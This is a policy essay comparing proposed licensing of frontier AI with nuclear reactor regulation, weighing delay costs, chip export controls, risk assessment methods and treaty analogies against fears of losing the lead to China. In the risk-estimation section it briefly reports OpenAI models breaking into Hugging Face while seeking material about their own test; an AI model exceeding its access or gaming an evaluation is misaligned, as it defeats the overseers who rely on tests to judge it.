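A wait of the same length would delay an AI model proportionally more than a reactor. Chinese companies take five to six years to build a reactor, and construction at Vogtle took about 11. The most capable AI systems take months to train, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A three-month wait would add 5 per cent to a five-year construction project but 50 per cent to a six-month training run. A reactor can run for 60 years or more, so the wait would take up less than half a per cent of its working life, while a model that stays at the frontier for six months would lose half its time there.

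This difference strengthens the argument against licensing. A reactor that opens three months late does not affect which country leads in nuclear energy, but three months is a third to a half of the American lead in AI models. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China was once up to five years behind. A three-month review would have used up only a twentieth of a five-year lead.

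However, short projects help a regulator learn. The NRC took more than six years to issue combined licences for 14 reactors. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to train frontier models, each once or twice a year. Five such companies would still give a regulator five to ten cases a year. The regulator could see the effects of a bad rule within months and correct it before companies lost the ability to build anything.

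### Interest and idle chips

The financing cost of delay is much smaller for an AI model than for a reactor. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 billion at 8 per cent to build a reactor and waits a year for permission to run it. The wait costs $800 million in interest. If a developer has spent $1 billion training a model and waits three months to release it, the interest at the same rate is $20 million. The developer's bigger worry is losing sales to competitors.

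Chips are a more serious expense, because they lose value as better ones come out. A developer with $50 billion of chips that last five years loses about $2.5 billion of their value every quarter. During a review before release, the developer can still use the chips to serve customers or train the next model, so it wastes little of that money. A company waiting for permission to train might have to leave some chips idle. The interest costs that made delay so damaging for reactors are therefore a poor reason to oppose a release licence, but a training licence could be expensive in a similar way.

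Correcting a fault is also usually cheaper in software than in a nuclear plant, where it can mean tearing cables out of a half-built control room. Belfield suggests that a regulator with doubts about a finished model could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. But a fault from the first large stage of training might force the developer to start again.

### Copies

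Every reactor needs its own site, concrete and crew, and the NRC has to inspect each one. A developer trains a model once and then copies it, so all the users share the cost of one review. A $50 million review of a model with 100 million users would cost 50 cents per user. This weakens the argument that regulating AI like nuclear power would hand leadership to China, because licensing would add far less to the price of AI than it did to the price of nuclear power.

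But copying also lets a rival take customers much faster. China has sold power reactors only to Pakistan, while people all over the world can download a Chinese model within days of its release. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* adds that outside companies can then run the model on their own computers, so the Chinese developer Moonshot doesn't have to supply the chips. China's chip shortage therefore limits its market share less than it limits its training. This strengthens the argument that regulating AI like nuclear power would hand leadership to China, if leadership is measured by market share.

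Copying also makes mistakes harder to undo. The NRC could shut down Peach Bottom, but no regulator can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That is a good reason to check such models before release instead of afterwards. The same reason applies to Chinese models, but an American licence could not keep most of them off the internet.

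### Substitutes

When utilities cancelled their reactors, customers got the same electricity from coal and gas, so even a moderate increase in the cost of nuclear power could make a reactor not worth building. No cheaper product does everything the best AI models do, so developers could probably pass on to their customers a cost increase that would have stopped a reactor. For this reason, a licence should do less damage to AI than to nuclear power.

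If regulation delays the newest American AI model, businesses may try a Chinese one, an option American electricity customers never had with nuclear reactors. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) says that Chinese models offer 90 per cent of the capabilities of American ones at lower prices.

If a model 90 per cent as good as the best is enough for most work, most customers would lose little by using the previous American model for another three months while a regulator reviewed the new one. The delay would mainly hurt people who need the best model available, such as those defending networks against AI-enabled attacks. The regulator could reduce that harm by letting selected defenders use the new model during the review.

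### Estimating the risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975, as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as core damage, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a power cut, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails.

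Both methods assume that engineers can identify most of the possible failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues think this suits reactors, whose parts and operating limits are well known. It suits frontier AI poorly, because people use these systems in settings that nobody planned for, and the systems can fail in ways that hide the error. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation that traces paths from a system's abilities to possible harms and gives each risk a band instead of a single probability. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that assessors have to consider effects on society as well as technical failures. The European code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what those are.

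This strengthens the argument, because a company can't plan for a review if nobody knows what evidence will satisfy the regulator. A regulator still working out its methods is also likely to change its requirements often.

But immature methods need not rule out licensing. Utilities had ordered almost all of today's American reactors before the 1975 study. Regulators judged those designs against engineering rules and a set of accidents that each plant had to withstand. An AI regulator could start the same way, with a list of attacks and failures that a developer's safeguards must stop.

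AI is also easier to test, because a developer can run a model through the same kind of task as often as it likes, while nobody can melt down a reactor thousands of times to see how often the safety systems fail. About 30,000 tests without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model fails less than once in 10,000 tries. But this holds only for situations like those in the tests, and only if the model behaves the same way outside them. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for material about the test they were taking, so a regulator has to allow for a model detecting that it is being tested.

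*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that nuclear researchers devised the first risk-analysis frameworks at the height of the Cold War, so competition with a rival did not stop Americans from developing these methods for reactors. The paper warns that military use of AI may be heading for a race to the bottom instead.

### Where the harm falls

A reactor accident does most of its harm near the plant. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, but the NRC's main evacuation planning covers only about ten miles around a large reactor. Criminals could use an AI model to do harm in any country, wherever it was trained. American licensing would do little to prevent harm from Chinese models, which weakens the case for regulating alone. But an unsafe American model also puts far more people at risk than an unsafe reactor does, so it matters more that a regulator catches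 it.

Because the danger from reactors was local, local people and state officials demanded a say, and at Shoreham the state helped close a plant that the NRC had licensed. An AI model poses no local danger that would require neighbours to evacuate. Some people who live near data centres object to the noise and electricity use, but Congress could license models without giving those people a role. AI developers might then avoid some of the opposition that delayed reactors.

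In return for the nuclear industry's obligations, Congress also passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what companies have to pay after an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, and says the cap equals the maximum insurance available to the industry. Congress could offset part of the burden of inspections by offering a similar cap to AI developers who accept them. Sacks rejected a related exchange in September, when he refused to let an approval process take precedence over product liability. A cap would also be harder to set for AI, because insurers can estimate how many people live near a reactor but not how many a model might harm.

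### How quickly rules go out of date

The average American reactor is almost 45 years old, so a rule about cooling pumps can stay useful for decades. AI rules go out of date much faster. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that frontier AI regulation was government policy in the United States, citing President Biden's executive order on AI, but Trump revoked the order four months later.

A threshold based on compute can go out of date as training runs grow. Belfield projected that the largest training run would grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, released in 2023, and 2030, which is nearly fourfold a year. If Congress set a threshold equal to the largest current run, the largest run two years later would be about 14 times the threshold, and many smaller developers would have crossed it. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few systems. If they don't,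 the burden will spread to companies the law was never meant to cover.

Outdated rules would make AI companies spend time on tests that no longer matter, which strengthens the argument that nuclear-style regulation would help China take the lead. But reactor builders suffered most when the rules changed during construction. Training an AI model takes months, so a regulator could apply each new rule only to models whose training had not yet begun. It could then revise its rules every year without disrupting a project, which the NRC could hardly have done with plants that took 14 years to build.

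### Reactors and bombs

People who compare AI to nuclear technology often mean weapons instead of power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Some study the technology's early years, while others study the rivalry between states or the treaties that followed. Research on domestic safety regulation by bodies such as the NRC is relatively new, and the researchers are fairly optimistic that governments can adapt existing methods.

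Switching between comparisons with nuclear weapons and nuclear reactors can make the argument against licensing AI look stronger than it is. Someone might use the bomb to show that coming second would be a disaster, then use reactors to show that licensing would be ruinous. But the United States bars private companies from building nuclear weapons at all, so if AI is like the bomb, a licence is a mild form of control. If AI is more like a reactor, licensing may well be expensive, but coming second should be bearable, as it has been in nuclear energy.

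### The Manhattan Project

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites both in arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

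An American president can order the use of nuclear weapons alone. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use them first. In her most useful comparison, Gibbons sees a similar concentration of power when the head of an AI company decides to release a model that could eventually help others harm millions of people. The two decisions are not equally grave, because the harm from a model would come later and through other people's choices. But her point supports requiring a second opinion before release, which a licensing body could provide.

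The Manhattan Project is a strange model for anyone who wants to keep the government out of AI, because the government paid for the work, owned the results and controlled what the scientists could publish. It is also a discouraging precedent for staying ahead of China. Soviet spies penetrated the project despite its secrecy, and the American monopoly lasted only four years, as Asia Society points out. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the spying that rivals would stay close behind even a very secretive AI project, so its leaders should not leave safety work until just before they succeed.

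### Arms races

Most of the researchers Hatz reviewed don't consider AI development as a whole an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses, though they think there could be a race in military AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), which Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania co-wrote, argues that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, so an old model doesn't transform a country's position the way even an old, crude atomic bomb does.

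This affects premise 5, that losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. If power rises gradually with ability, a country that falls a few months behind loses only some of its power. Even the history of nuclear weapons gives little reason to fear coming second. The Soviet Union needed its own bomb but didn't need to get one first. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that coming second, third or even fourth in nuclear weapons made much difference during the Cold War.

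AI Frontiers concedes that a breakthrough in superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. Someone who expects this can still argue for racing, but needs to support the argument with evidence about AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

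Some strategists accept the comparison and propose deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power could attack a rival's data centres if that rival tried to dominate the world with AI. If the threat worked, the United States could regulate more strictly without fearing that China would use a temporary lead to take over. But China could make the same threat, and each government would have to judge from outside whether the other was about to succeed, so a mistake could start a war.

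The Cold War also produced cooperation that slowed neither the United States nor the Soviet Union. American experts shared safety ideas with the Soviets, including how to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) suggests that rivals could do the same with AI. A study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz summarises, found that sharing safety ideas was harder for complex technologies, because explaining how they worked risked revealing secrets. China and the United States could probably exchange warnings about a type of failure more easily than the details of a safeguard built into a model.

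### A treaty for chips

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and they gain access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI version of the treaty would need something physical to control, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

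AI Frontiers objects that chips are much harder to withhold than uranium or plutonium, because smugglers and Chinese manufacturers both weaken controls on them. Better methods also let developers do more with the chips they have. Once someone has discovered a method, others can copy it indefinitely, whereas every new bomb needs more nuclear material. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* adds that inspectors can detect radioactive material at a border, but chips give off no radiation.

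Belfield answers that chips are easier to control in one way. Each type of equipment on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. His point about making chips and the objection about smuggling them are both sound, because a government can restrict new supplies more easily than it can find the chips already sold. Restricting new chips still matters because old ones soon become obsolete, whereas uranium enriched in 1970 is as good for a bomb now as it was then.

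The high correlation between compute and test scores is less helpful than it looks because each model's score reflects the efficiency possible when developers built it. A follower can later reach the same score with less compute.

China's position under the nuclear treaty is quite different from its position in the race that Trump describes. China tested a bomb in 1964 and is one of the five recognised weapon states, so the treaty never required it to disarm before the others did. A similar treaty on AI would probably have the United States and China agree to keep dangerous systems from everyone else. In a RAND study reported by Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the nuclear treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They contrast it with the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body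 would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would have the same reason to reject an AI treaty that preserved the American lead.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let countries import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for frontier AI. China could gain chips by accepting inspection, which gives it a reason to regulate that an American law alone does not. But the American government would have to give up some of its current export controls, which would shrink its lead in compute, and China would keep the chips it had imported even if it later broke the agreement.

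### An IAEA for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency sets standards, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. It leaves licensing power plants to national regulators. An international AI agency on this model would therefore add to national licensing instead of replacing it.

Belfield proposes introducing the national rules in stages. At first, companies would notify the government before large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually they would need approval. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and inspectors might visit. Regulators could also decide whether a company may release a high-risk model. An international agency would make countries' rules more alike and check that countries applied them, which might reassure the United States that China was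 not secretly training more dangerous systems.

Critics say that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that training is tangible, because by 2030 a frontier run might use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, make a similar point about the buildings, energy and chips behind digital technology. This argument is persuasive for large training runs, but it helps much less with a finished model, which a company can copy onto a few disks, or with later training that uses little compute. Belfield says that his proposals would lose much of their justification if developers found ways to make powerful models with far less compute or to spread training over many sites.

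Backovsky and Bryson value the IAEA's independence as well as its inspections. In 2003 its director contradicted American claims about Iraq before the United Nations Security Council. An agency that could publicly contradict the United States would be more credible to China. Critics reply that the IAEA has often struggled to enforce its findings. North Korea expelled its inspectors and went on to test a bomb in 2006.

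Timing is a more serious problem for AI. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and its early inspection rules covered only research and small power reactors. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build. An agency that took that long could not protect an American lead of six to nine months, so a president who wanted to regulate next year would need a quicker arrangement with China. China is also promoting its own body. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that on 17 July Xi promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

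The AI Frontiers article rejects an "IAEA for AI" and prefers bodies that set standards for particular uses. Its examples include the Food and Drug Administration, whose approval process Sacks does not want copied for AI. The article is therefore a good argument against treating AI as a weapon to keep from other countries, but not an argument against domestic licensing.

### The Atomic Energy Act

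In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, read nuclear history in almost the opposite way to Scholl. They praise the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies develop nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and credit this system with helping the United States to innovate and lead for generations. They want clear, central rules for AI so that the country can compete with China.

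Utilities placed nearly all their reactor orders under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, so federal licensing did not prevent rapid growth. But the same act was still in force when the orders stopped, so it can't explain both the boom and the collapse. The details of regulation, along with demand and finance, must have mattered more than having one federal regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which may also have helped the industry but made the commission a less trustworthy judge of safety.

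Nuclear regulation was never entirely centralized either. *State Authority to Regulate Nuclear Power* (Heflin, 2023) explains that federal law controls radiation safety, while states keep authority over need, reliability and cost. In 1976, California used this authority to pass a law that halted approval of new plants until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

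Supporters of one national AI rulebook would therefore have to say which powers the states would keep. The Carnegie Endowment has found that Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it, so supporters would also need federal rules. Sacks and FDD both want central rules, but a law modelled on the 1954 act would require a licence, which Sacks opposes.

One part of the act may already affect AI. It restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even if a private person works it out independently. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* examines how this restriction might apply to a model that could work out how to build a bomb, and whether it would limit what states can do about such models. These questions concern one dangerous ability and have little bearing on most frontier AI.

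### Weapon or energy?

In July 2026 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat argued in *China’s AI play is different from America’s* that the United States treats frontier AI like a nuclear weapon, to be guarded closely, while China treats it like nuclear energy, to be shared and sold. His main evidence was that Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3, even though the model came close to the best American ones. He also allowed for a more cynical explanation. China may be betting that open models will undermine American companies if AI is fairly safe, and that a disaster would turn the American public against AI even if a Chinese model caused it.

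Douthat concluded that "it avails the would-be regulators nothing to slow American progress" if China thinks it is in a different kind of contest. This supports premise 4, that China would not slow down too, because a government that sees little danger has little reason to hold back. But it weakens premise 5, because the United States has less to fear from losing a few months if China is not trying to build a decisive weapon. Chinese companies could still build something dangerous by accident, and Beijing could change its mind once its models were ahead.

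The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied on 22 July with *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), which found the analogy imprecise but largely welcomed it. The editorial blamed American export controls on a Cold War mentality and presented open models as a public good. It said that international standards, cooperation and safety regulation had made nuclear energy usable. The Chinese version changed Douthat's description of nuclear energy from a "lower-risk" technology to one whose risk was controllable, which makes China sound more attentive to safety than he had suggested.

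The Global Times is state media, so its editorial is good evidence of how Beijing wants others to see its policy but weak evidence of Beijing's motives. Giving models away also helps Chinese companies win users from American competitors. The editorial's comparison implies much stricter rules than China has, because Chinese companies need approval to build a reactor but not to train a frontier model. If Beijing regulated frontier AI as it regulates nuclear energy, premise 4 would be much weaker.

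### What an analogy can do

Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, shows which mistakes to avoid and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also provide mechanisms to try. Experience with reactor construction suggests that a regulator should fix its requirements before a company commits its money, and that inspectors learn more by working on site than by reading reports. A government could try both practices with a few AI developers, record how many weeks each review took and compare the faults inspectors found with those the company reported.

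Nuclear history cannot be used to predict the effects of licensing AI. Nuclear power's delays came from concrete, interest rates and electricity demand as well as from the NRC, and nobody can rerun that history with lighter rules to separate the causes. Only evidence about AI can show how many weeks a licence would take off the American lead, and whether Chinese developers would use those weeks to catch up.
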